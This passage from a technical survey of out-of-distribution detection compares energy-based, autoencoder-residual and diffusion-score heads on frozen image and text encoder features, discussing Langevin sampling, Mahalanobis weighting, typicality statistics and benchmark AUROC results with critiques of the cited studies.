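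Suppose the features of a class lie on a ring of radius R in two dimensions. The fitted Gaussian has its mean at the empty centre and a variance of R²/2 in every direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance is therefore 2 on the ring and 0 at the centre, so an OOD input at the centre scores as more familiar than every ID input. The Gaussian works well outside the ring, where the squared distance reaches 18 at three times the radius.

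The log density of a Gaussian falls by half the squared distance. If training raises E to 4 at the centre and leaves it at 0 elsewhere, the scores are as follows, up to a constant:

| Position | log q(z) | −E(z) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty centre | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| On the ring | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Three times the radius | −9 | 0 | −9 |

The network fixes the near-OOD mistake, and the Gaussian still rejects the distant point, even though the network has learned nothing about it. This combination is fairly robust because, far from the data, the output E of a ReLU network changes at most in proportion to distance, while −log q grows with the square of distance. Lafon and colleagues scale their features to length 1, which limits how far any input can be from the data, but a deviation in a direction where ID features hardly vary can still make the Gaussian's squared distance very large.

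### Training by sampling from the model

Maximum likelihood training raises the density that the model gives to the ID features. For one feature vector, the loss is

−log p(z) = E(z) − log q(z) + log Z

where Z is the normalising constant. The middle term does not depend on the network's weights θ. The gradient of log Z is minus the average gradient of E under the model's own density, so the average gradient of the loss is

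average of ∇_θ E(z) over ID features − average of ∇_θ E(z′) over samples z′ from p

The first part of the gradient lowers the energy of real features, and the second raises the energy of samples from the model. Once the samples have the same distribution as the real features, the two parts cancel and training has converged. Each update has four steps:

1. Take a batch of stored ID features.
2. Draw starting points from the Gaussian mixture q.
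3. Move each starting point towards lower total energy in 20 small steps, adding a little random noise at each step. This is called Langevin sampling.
4. Update the network to lower E at the real features and raise it at the samples.

In step 3, a point moves according to

z_{t+1} = z_t − α_t ∇_z [E(z_t) − log q(z_t)] + noise

where α_t is the step size. In the ring example, 22% of the draws from q fall within half the ring's radius of the centre, where there are no real features. Step 4 raises the energy there until the samples stop landing in the gap.

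With perfect training, E(z) equals log q(z) − log p_in(z) plus a constant. This is the negative log of the density ratio that a binary discriminator would learn if its training outliers were drawn from q. One could therefore train the same correction with ordinary cross-entropy, without Langevin steps, but Lafon and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

The network has four hidden layers of 1,024 units on 512 features, or about 3.7 million parameters. That is large for a score head, roughly a sixth the size of the ResNet-34 encoder. Training takes 20 epochs, and each update needs about 20 extra forward and backward passes through the head, but none through the encoder. A penalty on the squared value of E keeps the correction from overwhelming the Gaussian part. The head is trained without outliers, but the method needs class labels for the Gaussian mixture.

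### What the correction adds

Lafon and colleagues trained the encoder on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and then froze it. They tested on near-OOD sets (the other CIFAR dataset and TinyImageNet), a middle group of scene photographs, and far-OOD sets of textures and house numbers. The table gives AUROC for each of the model's two parts alone, for both together, and for k-nearest neighbours.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, middle | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, middle | CIFAR-100, far |
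|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian part alone | 0.893 | 0.918 | 0.988 | 0.753 | 0.742 | 0.944 |
| Learned energy alone | 0.902 | 0.932 | 0.973 | 0.757 | 0.734 | 0.876 |
| Both | 0.899 | 0.925 | 0.986 | 0.763 | 0.748 | 0.946 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.905 | 0.934 | 0.973 | 0.786 | 0.757 | 0.908 |

Adding the learned part to the Gaussian part raises AUROC on near and middle sets, as intended, but only by 0.006 to 0.010. Average AUROC rises from 0.933 to 0.937 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.813 to 0.819 on CIFAR-100. Lafon and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs, so some of these differences could be noise.

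The Gaussian part matters most for far-OOD inputs on CIFAR-100, where removing it raises FPR95 from 27.0% to 63.0%. But on CIFAR-10, the learned energy alone does better than the combination on near and middle sets, and its average FPR95 is slightly lower (31.3% against 32.4%). The penalty on E was a hundred times stronger in the combined model, which may have prevented the full correction.

Nearest neighbours needs no training and has an average AUROC of 0.937 on CIFAR-10 and 0.820 on CIFAR-100, almost the same as the combined model. The trained head has a lower average FPR95 on CIFAR-100, 65.0% against 70.7%, because of its results on the far-OOD sets. It also takes up about 15 megabytes, compared with about 100 for the stored features that nearest neighbours searches, so a team with memory to spare has little reason to train it.

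### Regions the sampler misses

Training by sampling corrects a false low-energy region only if samples reach it. A chain of Langevin steps tends to stay in the low-energy region where it started, because leaving requires passing through high energy, which a short chain rarely does. This is called poor mixing. Lafon and colleagues show it on a two-dimensional dataset of nine cross-shaped clusters in a three-by-three grid. An energy model trained without a Gaussian mixture struggled to cover all nine clusters, even though the same kind of model used 200 steps per sample instead of 20 in their image experiments. The Gaussian mixture and the combined model both covered all nine.

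Where the chains start makes a large difference. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, tried several common strategies on a mixture of eight Gaussian clusters:

- Chains that started at training points and took only a few steps never reached the space between the clusters, and the model kept a false peak of density there.
- Chains that continued from one update to the next bunched together in a few clusters, so the estimated density oscillated.
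- Occasional restarts from random noise gave good samples but a poor density. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to a model that has learned to carry noise to the data in a fixed number of steps, without learning the density itself.

In the ring example, short chains from the training points would also not reach the centre. Lafon and colleagues' chains start from the Gaussian mixture, so many start where the Gaussian is wrong.

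The ring makes the method look better than it is in one respect, because the ring has only two dimensions. A draw from a 512-dimensional Gaussian has a chance below 10⁻⁷⁰ of falling within half the typical distance from the mean, even though the density is highest at the mean. Samples would practically never land that close to a class mean, so whether the head detects an OOD feature there depends on how the network generalises from the places samples do reach.

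Sampling remains a problem for much larger models. In *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis*, Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026) trained an energy model with 609 million parameters on compressed ImageNet images. They name poor mixing in high dimensions as a main obstacle and note that the error in the gradient is largest when the sampler fails to reach the model's low-energy regions. The model generates convincing images, but good samples evidently do not guarantee good OOD detection. Its AUROC averaged 0.717 over four OOD sets, with 0.904 on photographs of plants and animals and 0.636 on Places.

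A more targeted approach generates samples only near the data. Yoon, Noh and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Based Models for Anomaly Detection*, compress a training example with a separate autoencoder, add noise to the compressed version, rebuild it and start a short chain from the result. On images, this changes features such as colour and shape instead of adding random specks, so the samples are harder to tell from real data. The chains no longer have to cover the whole space, but which near-OOD inputs the samples resemble now depends on the autoencoder.

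### Rebuilding features

An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer, the bottleneck, and then tries to rebuild it. Trained on ID features, it learns the patterns that let it rebuild them from fewer numbers. An unfamiliar feature should break those patterns and come out wrong. If ẑ is the rebuilt version of z, the plain score is

S(z) = −‖r‖², where r = z − ẑ

and r is called the residual. The score needs neither class labels nor a density.

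The linear version needs no gradient training. It finds the d directions in which the ID features vary most and keeps only the part of z along them. In *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-Of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection*, Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2022) call the length of the discarded part the feature reconstruction error. Both fitting and scoring run efficiently on an ordinary CPU.

A linear method with a bottleneck of one number fails on the ring because the empty centre is the mean of the data, so the method rebuilds it perfectly. A non-linear autoencoder can bend its one-dimensional path around the ring. It must then rebuild the centre as a point on that path, which gives a residual about as long as the ring's radius. If the bottleneck had two numbers, the autoencoder could copy every input, and the score would detect nothing.

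### Weighing the error by direction

A more flexible autoencoder is often worse than a linear one at detecting unfamiliar features, contrary to what one would expect. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) attribute this to the plain score, which weights errors in every direction equally, although an autoencoder reconstructs some directions of the ID features much more precisely than others.

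Suppose that ID residuals have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.2 in another. The table compares a typical ID input with an OOD input whose error in the second direction is six standard deviations:

| | Residual | Plain squared error | Error in units of ID variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID input | (2.5, 0.1) | 6.26 | 1.81 |
| OOD input | (0.5, 1.2) | 1.69 | 36.06 |

The plain error ranks the OOD input as more familiar, because ordinary noise in the first direction swamps the unusual error in the second. Dividing each squared error by its ID variance reverses the order. MaRS, short for Mahalanobis Residual Scoring, does this in all directions at once:

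S(z) = −rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the residuals on ID data. The autoencoder and its training stay the same.

On a set of tissue images, Di Salvo and colleagues found that fewer than a third of the directions accounted for over 90% of the variance of the ID residuals. They then compared squared residuals for ID images with those for OOD samples, which were breast cells from an unrelated application. The ratio of OOD to ID squared residuals was on average 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in the others. This matches Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding for raw features.

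The frozen encoder in the main experiments is a small vision transformer that outputs 384 numbers per image and has had no medical fine-tuning. The head narrows them to 192 and then to 128 before expanding them again, which takes about 200,000 parameters, and training lasts 50 epochs. The tests cover three kinds of medical image:

- **Tissue.** The ID data are crops of cells from stained slides. The shifts are new scanners, other cancers and species (near-OOD), and cell samples from unrelated applications (far-OOD). The splits come from Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical OOD benchmarks.
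- **Chest X-rays.** Adults are ID and children are OOD.
- **Skin.** Lesions that do not arise from pigment cells are ID, with only 1,535 training images. Lesions that do, a group that includes melanoma, are OOD.

The two plain-error baselines follow *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020). The strongest baseline, from *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), is the Mahalanobis distance with class labels on features scaled to length 1. All figures are AUROCs.

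| Score | Tissue, new scanner | Tissue, near-OOD | Tissue, far-OOD | X-ray | Skin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.467 | 0.489 | 0.627 | 0.716 | 0.490 | 0.558 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.909 | 0.801 | 1.000 | 0.906 | 0.574 | 0.838 |
| Linear reconstruction, plain error | 0.921 | 0.829 | 1.000 | 0.929 | 0.573 | 0.850 |
| Autoencoder, plain error | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.999 | 0.927 | 0.509 | 0.816 |
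| Mahalanobis++ | 0.926 | 0.838 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.572 | 0.853 |
| MaRS | 0.934 | 0.834 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.592 | 0.860 |

Changing how the score measures the residual raises the autoencoder's average from 0.816 to 0.860 and lowers its average FPR95 from 50.7% to 42.7%. This is good evidence for the diagnosis, since nothing else about the head changed. MaRS, which uses no class labels, also beats Mahalanobis++ on average, but by only 0.007.

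Di Salvo and colleagues report that this lead is statistically significant, using a test that pairs three training runs with each of five test sets. But Mahalanobis++ gives the same result on every run, and three runs on one test set are not independent evidence. If each test set counts once, MaRS wins three comparisons and loses two, and the same test gives a p-value of 0.31. None of the methods is useful on the skin images, where the best result is 0.592.

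It is also unclear how much the trained autoencoder contributes. The linear method with plain error, which needs no gradient training, is already at 0.850. Combining it with the Mahalanobis weighting would leave a familiar formula. Written out by principal direction, the label-free Mahalanobis distance is

Σ_i (u_iᵀ(z − μ))² / λ_i

where u_i is a direction and λ_i the variance along it. A linear autoencoder with a bottleneck of 128 removes the terms for the 128 directions with the most variance and keeps the others. Di Salvo and colleagues test neither this closed-form version nor the full label-free distance, so their results cannot separate the benefit of the non-linear autoencoder from the benefit of weighting by variance.

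In their encoder ablations, Mahalanobis++ generally got worse when they moved from small encoders to versions with 768 features, perhaps because a larger covariance matrix is harder to estimate, while MaRS did not. The two methods also need different feature preparation. Müller and Hein found that feature lengths vary so much that the Gaussian assumption fails, and that scaling every vector to length 1 helps. Di Salvo and colleagues take features from before the encoder's final normalisation layer, because normalising flattens the differences in variance that MaRS relies on. In their tests, normalisation improved the baselines and worsened MaRS. A team that reuses cached features would have to check whether they were normalised.

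### Unfamiliar features that come out right

A reconstruction head misses an OOD input when it rebuilds that input's feature accurately. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that this can happen arbitrarily far from the training data. Suppose every training point has the form (t, t), with t between 0 and 1. A linear autoencoder with a one-dimensional bottleneck learns the diagonal and rebuilds those points perfectly. It also rebuilds (1000, 1000) perfectly, because the line it learns extends beyond the training points.

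ReLU networks can behave the same way because they also become linear far from the data. Sigmoid units level off, which mostly prevents this, but Bouman and Heskes found that networks with sigmoid units can still accurately reconstruct points in the gap between two clusters.

Such failures also occurred on images of handwritten digits. An autoencoder trained on 4s, 5s and 7s, with a bottleneck of two numbers, rebuilt an artificial shape that was none of these digits with an error of 0.014. The lowest error on any training image was 8.47, about 600 times higher. Another autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, rebuilt a blend of the two almost perfectly. The failures depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and some disappeared in one epoch and came back in the next. Someone with only ID data could not detect them from the training loss. These autoencoders worked on pixels, and nobody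 has reported an equivalent search on MaRS, but the same argument applies to its head.

The Mahalanobis weighting doesn't help here, because rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r is zero whenever r is. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (Denouden, Salay and colleagues, 2018) addresses the problem by also measuring how far an input lies from the ID data inside the bottleneck. The point (1000, 1000) has no residual, but its bottleneck value is far outside the normal range. In the linear case, adding this distance to MaRS's score restores the 128 missing terms, giving the full label-free Mahalanobis distance. The added distance helps less with inputs that fall between classes, because their bottleneck values can be within the normal range.

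Yoon, Noh and Park's solution combines the two designs of head. Their normalised autoencoder treats the reconstruction error as an energy:

p(x) ∝ exp(−‖x − x̂‖² / T)

where x̂ is the rebuilt input and T is a temperature. Training lowers the error on real data and raises it on samples from the model. An outlier that the autoencoder rebuilds well has low energy, so it should turn up among the samples, and training then makes the autoencoder worse at rebuilding it. An ordinary autoencoder trained on digits could rebuild plain black images and letters from other alphabets, and the normalised one was much less prone to this.

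The safeguard works only if the sampler reaches the outlier, so poor mixing becomes a problem again. Yoon and colleagues reduce this problem by starting each chain from a decoder output, where reconstruction error tends to be low. The more recent *Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection* (2026) trains a separate energy model alongside an autoencoder and uses the energy as its OOD score, but its tests are again on handwritten digits.

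Bouman and Heskes recommend searching a trained autoencoder for inputs that it rebuilds well but should not. If the bottleneck is small, one can pass a grid of bottleneck values through the decoder and look for outputs far from the data that have low reconstruction error. A bottleneck of 128 numbers is too large for a grid, so the search would have to follow gradients. This takes little compute on stored features because it never runs the frozen encoder. But a feature vector found this way may not correspond to any real image, so a team would still have to work out whether the frozen encoder could produce it.

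## A small diffusion model compared with a covariance matrix

An energy head has to draw samples from its own model during training, and its errors stay uncorrected in regions the sampler misses. A diffusion model avoids this problem because it learns by removing noise added to real features. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compares a small diffusion model, trained as a score head, with the label-free Mahalanobis distance on the same frozen features. The comparison covers 59 pairings of an encoder with a detection task, 51 on images and 8 on text. Neither detector uses class labels or training outliers, so the comparison shows how much a trained head improves on a mean and a covariance matrix. On the largest encoders, the covariance matrix does very slightly better than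 the diffusion model.

### Learning a gradient by removing noise

Training takes a stored ID feature vector z and adds Gaussian noise of size σ, which gives z̃ = z + σε. A network D then learns to recover z by minimising the average of

‖D(z̃, σ) − z‖²

The score head cannot recover z exactly, because many different features could have produced the same z̃. The output with the lowest expected squared error is the average of those features, weighted by how likely each one is given z̃.

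This average also gives the slope of the density. The density of the noisy features is

p_σ(z̃) = ∫ p_in(z) N(z̃; z, σ²I) dz

Differentiating the Gaussian with respect to z̃ multiplies it by (z − z̃)/σ². Dividing the result by p_σ(z̃) turns the integral into an average over the possible originals, which is what the network has learned to output. The gradient of the log density is therefore

g(z̃) = ∇ log p_σ(z̃) = (D(z̃, σ) − z̃) / σ²

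Suppose one feature has distribution N(0,1) and σ is 0.1. For a noisy value of 2, the best guess at the original is 1.980, slightly closer to the mean. The gradient is (1.980 − 2)/0.01, or about −1.98, which points back towards the bulk of the data.

Diffusion researchers call this gradient the "score". It is a vector with one number per feature, whereas the detection score S(z) is a single number. The normalising constant that made energy models hard to train does not depend on z, so it has no effect on the gradient.

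### Why high density can mislead

An input in a high-density region is not necessarily familiar, because draws from a high-dimensional Gaussian practically never land near the mean, where the density is highest. In 100 dimensions, a standard Gaussian's density at the origin is e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times its density at a distance of 10, but a thin shell at radius 10 has 10⁹⁹ times the volume of an equally thin shell at radius 1. The falling density and growing volume balance near radius √100 = 10, where almost all draws land. Information theorists call this region the typical set.

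Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspected that this effect explained a puzzling failure of image models. Glow, a generative model trained on CIFAR-10, assigned a higher density to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own images, yet it never generated anything that looked like a house number. They compare this to a Gaussian over images whose mean is a plain grey image. That image has the highest density, but no sample from the Gaussian looks like it.

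Their remedy is to check whether an input's log density is close to the average for ID data, rather than whether it is high. This test still misses OOD inputs that lie in the model's typical set.

### Gradient and curvature

The three authors of the 2026 comparison had already proposed a different test of typicality in *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025). It needs only the gradient g(z) and the curvature κ(z), which is minus the sum of the second derivatives of the log density:

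κ(z) = −Σ_i ∂² log p(z) / ∂z_i²

The rules of differentiation give

κ(z) = ‖g(z)‖² − (1/p(z)) Σ_i ∂²p(z) / ∂z_i²

To average this over the distribution, one multiplies by p(z) and integrates. The last term becomes the integral of the second derivatives of p, which is zero if the density levels off to zero far from the data. On average, then, the squared length of the gradient equals the curvature. This suggests the statistic

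T(z) = ‖g(z)‖² / κ(z)

Equal averages do not force T to be 1 at every familiar point. In many dimensions, however, both quantities are sums of many terms and often vary little from one draw to the next, so T tends to stay near a constant value. For the 100-dimensional Gaussian, g(z) = −z and κ(z) = 100, so T is the squared radius divided by 100:

| Distance from the origin | Log density, relative to the peak | T |
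|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −12.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | −50 | 1 |
| 15 | −112.5 | 2.25 |

About 95% of draws have a T between 0.74 and 1.30. The origin has the highest density, but its T of 0 is far outside that range.

For this Gaussian, T is just the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of dimensions. The two differ when the variance is not the same in every direction. If a_i is the deviation along the i-th principal direction and λ_i is the variance there, the squared Mahalanobis distance is Σ a_i²/λ_i, while

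T = (Σ_i a_i²/λ_i²) / (Σ_i 1/λ_i)

Mahalanobis distance treats a deviation of two standard deviations the same in every direction. In T, such a deviation counts 25 times as much along a direction with variance 0.04 as along one with variance 1. The noise adds σ² to each variance, which reduces the factor to about 16 when σ = 0.1. For Gaussian features, the diffusion head would therefore learn another weighted sum of the same squared deviations. It can differ from the covariance score in more than these weights only when the features form clusters or curves.

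### From T to a detection score

At test time, Barkley and colleagues use a single noise level, about 0.09 in the main text and 0.099 in the appendix. Scoring an input takes four steps:

1. Run the frozen encoder to get z.
2. Run the diffusion head to get g(z).
3. Estimate κ(z) by multiplying the matrix of derivatives of g by a random vector.
4. Compute T(z) and look up how common that value is among ID features.

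Step 3 uses Hutchinson's estimator because computing the curvature κ exactly would take 2,560 products with ∇g, one for each feature. The estimator draws a random vector v whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of −vᵀ(∇g)v over such vectors equals κ, and one vector is often enough.

Step 4 is needed because raw values of T are not comparable between datasets or models. The head computes T for the ID training features, places a small Gaussian bump of width 0.2 on each value and averages the bumps into a smooth density h. The detection score is

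S(z) = log h(T(z))

An unusually low T is as much evidence that an input is out of distribution as an unusually high one. In the Gaussian example, the origin (T = 0) and a point at radius 14 (T ≈ 2) get similar scores, whereas the Mahalanobis distance ranks the origin as the most typical point.

It is unclear how much features need this protection. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) also trained a diffusion head on frozen features in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, but they used the log density itself as the OOD score, computing it by following the gradient field from each feature to pure noise. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, this failed on pixels in the way Nalisnick and colleagues describe, but worked on a classifier's features. On the features of a vision transformer trained with labels, it averaged an AUROC of 0.952 over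 four OOD sets, compared with 0.929 for a linear reconstruction method and 0.925 for nearest neighbours. Barkley and colleagues do not report the plain density for their own head, so we can't tell what T adds on the same features.

### What the head costs

The head, which Barkley and colleagues call ReSCOPED, is a six-layer network with 1,024 units per layer and about 8 million parameters. Training takes 150,000 steps with 256 feature vectors each, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations. This takes two minutes on one GPU, presumably excluding the time to run the encoder on the data. Ding and colleagues trained a 12-block head on ImageNet features in about 12 minutes on an RTX 4090.

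On the same type of GPU, the trained head adds about 5.4 milliseconds per prompt for Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters. This includes one pass through the head and the product in step 3.

The covariance score takes less work than the head but uses a similar amount of memory when there are many features. Fitting it takes one pass over the stored features and one matrix inversion, with no training schedule or noise level to choose. Barkley and colleagues give no timings for it. With 2,560 features, the inverse covariance matrix has 6.6 million entries, nearly as many as the head has parameters.

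ReSCOPED and the covariance score both need far less computation than running a diffusion model on pixels, where computing a likelihood can take 1,000 passes through a much larger network. They are also more accurate. In six tests with CIFAR-10 or photographs of celebrities as the ID data, the pixel-based *SCOPED* detector had an average AUROC of 0.852. ReSCOPED reached 0.988 on features from the large version of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The covariance score reached 0.991 on the same features, so the improvement came from the encoder, not the diffusion model.

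### Image results

The hardest image tests use ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, as the ID data. The OOD images come from NINCO and SSB-hard, whose classes closely resemble ImageNet's. The table gives the average AUROC over these two OOD datasets.

| DINOv3 encoder | Covariance | Diffusion head | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.707 | 0.614 | Covariance, by 0.093 |
| Base | 0.797 | 0.834 | Head, by 0.037 |
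| Large | 0.887 | 0.882 | Covariance, by 0.005 |

The gap between the two detectors shrinks as the encoder grows, and Barkley and colleagues conclude that detector choice matters less with scale. The encoder clearly matters more than the detector here. Moving from the small to the large version raises the covariance score's AUROC by 0.180 and the head's by 0.268. But the trend in the gap is based on three points, the higher-scoring detector changes twice, and the results include no spread over repeated training runs.

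Easier tests do not show the same trend. On nine pairings of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and celebrity photographs, the average gap is 0.001 for the small encoder, 0.004 for the base one and 0.002 for the large one. Both detectors already score close to the maximum with the small encoder, so there is hardly any gap to close.

A larger encoder does not always improve detection. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and house numbers as the OOD data, the covariance score's AUROC falls from 0.997 to 0.983 as DINOv3 grows. With the base version of DINOv2, the AUROC is only 0.829 on this supposedly far-OOD test, compared with 0.952 on CIFAR-100, which is near-OOD.

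### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

ReSCOPED on the large DINOv3 produced the frozen-encoder AUROC of 0.943 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 mentioned earlier. Barkley and colleagues describe this as a close match for the best fine-tuned encoders of 2021, which reached 0.955 and 0.962 using class labels. But the head misranks 5.7% of ID–OOD pairs, 1.5 times the 3.8% for the best 2021 result.

The frozen encoder is also newer and larger than the fine-tuned ones. The original DINO, which also learned from images without labels, is a better comparison for judging the value of freezing. It reached only 0.888 in Fort and colleagues' tests after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. So a frozen encoder can now beat an older fine-tuned one of the same family. It is still unclear whether fine-tuning DINOv3 would help, because Barkley and colleagues did not try it.

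### Language results

For text, the feature vector is the average of the encoder's hidden states, which are the vectors it computes for each token (a word or part of a word). One task uses CLINC150, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant. The ID requests belong to 150 known intents, such as checking a bank balance, and the OOD requests fit none of them. The other task uses film reviews from the SST dataset as ID data and sentences from other text collections as OOD data. BERT is an older and much smaller text encoder than any of the Qwen3 models.

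| Encoder | CLINC150, covariance | CLINC150, head | SST, covariance | SST, head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

With BERT, the head leads by 0.024 on CLINC150 but trails by 0.163 on SST. The study's clearest convergence is on SST with Qwen3, where the gap falls from 0.175 to 0.058 to 0.002. On CLINC150, the two detectors already perform equally well with the smallest Qwen3 model.

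The covariance score on SST is slightly better with BERT than with the largest Qwen3 model, so on this task a larger encoder narrows the gap between the two detectors without raising the best result. Fine-tuned BERT models reached at most 0.821 on CLINC150 and 0.981 on SST. The frozen Qwen3-4B scores well above them on CLINC150 but below them on SST.

These results favour the covariance matrix for a team that already runs a large encoder. With the largest model in each family, it does better on ImageNet-200, the nine easier image tests and both language tasks, though never by more than 0.005.

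### A gate before the answer

A language model processes the whole prompt, in a stage called prefill, before it generates an answer token by token. The hidden states that a detector needs are available at the end of prefill. Barkley and colleagues propose running ReSCOPED at this point, so that a system can reject an unfamiliar request or pass it to a fallback before generating anything. The language model needs no extra computation for this, so the only added delay is the 5.4 milliseconds that ReSCOPED takes.

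The gate can also score a prompt as it grows, by averaging the hidden states up to each token. Early scores are unstable because they average only a few tokens, while the head was trained on averages over complete requests. Barkley and colleagues show how the scores change for two CLINC150 requests, using a threshold that 99% of ID scores pass. The familiar request moves to the accepted side as more of it arrives, while the unfamiliar one stays on the rejected side for most of its length. They suggest the same method could monitor a model's answer during generation.

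Two examples show how the gate works, but not how often it would be right or what share of OOD requests it catches at that threshold. The area under the precision–recall curve, with OOD requests as the positive class, is 0.669 for the head and 0.683 for the covariance score. "Unfamiliar" here means only that a request falls outside the assistant's 150 intents. Qwen3 could presumably answer many of these requests well.

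### Does the choice of detector stop mattering?

Tests with more detectors support part of the conclusion. Ding and colleagues compared nearest neighbours, linear reconstruction and their diffusion head on three encoders trained without labels. The detectors' average AUROCs over four OOD sets ranged from 0.638 to 0.666 on the weakest encoder and from 0.922 to 0.932 on the strongest, DINOv2. With healthy tissue as the ID data and tumours as the OOD data, all three detectors scored about 0.61 on features from DINO and between 0.884 and 0.894 on features from Uni, a large encoder pretrained on tissue images.

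However, the detectors do not always perform similarly on a good encoder. On a smaller encoder pretrained on tissue, the same three detectors scored between 0.758 and 0.853. Their ranking also depends on the encoder. Among three transformers trained with labels, the diffusion head ranked first on the ViT whose results appear above and last on the other two. It also ranked last on all three convolutional networks. Ding and colleagues suggest this may be because those networks have larger feature vectors.

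Encoder size alone is also a poor guide. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) tests several detectors with ImageNet-1K as the ID data. On a large CLIP encoder, AUROC ranges from 0.695 for nearest neighbours to 0.845 for the relative Mahalanobis distance. On the smaller DINOv2 base encoder, it ranges only from 0.882 to 0.922. The experiment fitted each detector on 50 images per class, which may have put nearest neighbours at a disadvantage.

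If the choice of detector generally mattered less in larger models, the performance gap between maximum softmax probability and Mahalanobis distance should shrink too. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) reports results for three families of transformers in two sizes each, all fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table shows FPR95 averaged over five OOD sets.

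| Encoder family | Base size, softmax | Base size, Mahalanobis | Large size, softmax | Large size, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 53.7% | 35.7% | 44.8% | 25.3% |
| DeiT3 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 58.1% | 36.6% |
| CLIP | 49.0% | 33.5% | 45.0% | 29.7% |

The gap grows slightly for ViT and DeiT3 and barely changes for CLIP. These detectors use class labels, so the results do not contradict the label-free comparison, but they are evidence against extending it to all detectors.

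Janiak and colleagues offer a more specific explanation than scale. Across encoders, two properties of the ID features together track how well Mahalanobis scores perform: the number of directions in which features vary locally, and how quickly within-class variance falls from one principal direction to the next. Measuring both requires no OOD data.

The comparison is also limited because almost all of Barkley and colleagues' tests involve new classes or entirely different datasets, and none isolates a covariate shift such as blur or a new scanner. If an encoder discards information about blur, neither detector can find it, and a small gap in their performance would mean only that both had failed. This is a real possibility for the DINO family, since *Tippett-minimum Fusion* (2026) finds that DINOv2's insensitivity to image corruption makes it a hindrance in detecting such shifts.

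The head's noise level was also chosen using a single pair of datasets, with house numbers as ID and celebrity photographs as OOD. The method therefore makes mild use of OOD data, though it is otherwise fitted on ID data alone. The two datasets are very easy to tell apart, with an AUROC of at least 0.999 for every encoder in the final results, so the pair is little guide to which noise level suits a hard test.

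This choice of noise level would have been risky on pixels. In *SCOPED*, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and celebrity photographs as the OOD data, AUROC was 0.885 at the lowest noise level, 0.280 at a middle one and 0.867 at a higher one. Detection on features appears to be much less sensitive to the noise level. Barkley and colleagues varied it across all 59 pairings and found that detection worked best over a broad range, which included the level they had chosen. But their summary curve is an interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results at each noise level, so it could hide a minority of encoders or tasks that need a different level.

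## Three encoders that miss different kinds of shift

Barkley and colleagues left open how a diffusion head handles a covariate shift such as blur. Neelkamal Bhuyan takes up this question in *Tippett-minimum Fusion* (2026), the study mentioned above that found DINOv2 insensitive to image corruption. The study trains the same kind of head on three frozen encoders and tests each on new classes and corrupted images. No encoder does well on everything, and the best one for corrupted images is the worst for new classes.

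### The same head on three encoders

The ID data are CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels. The encoders are CLIP (512 features per image), DINOv2 (768), and a ResNet-50 pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs (2,048). Bhuyan trains two diffusion models per encoder, one on the raw features and one on features rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. The detection score is the log density, as in Ding and colleagues' work.

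The table gives AUROC for the version of each model that Bhuyan reports in the main results, and for k-nearest neighbours on the same encoder. The last column uses CIFAR-10C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise and blur.

| Encoder | Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Diffusion head | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
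| CLIP | k-nearest neighbours | 0.930 | 0.911 | 0.921 |
| DINOv2 | Diffusion head | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| DINOv2 | k-nearest neighbours | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.867 |
| ResNet-50 | Diffusion head | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| ResNet-50 | k-nearest neighbours | 0.970 | 0.775 | 0.936 |

With DINOv2, the diffusion head is close to chance on corrupted images. At a threshold that accepts 95% of clean images, it accepts 95.7% of corrupted ones, compared with 9.0% for the head on ResNet-50. On CIFAR-100's new classes, the head does better with DINOv2 than with ResNet-50.

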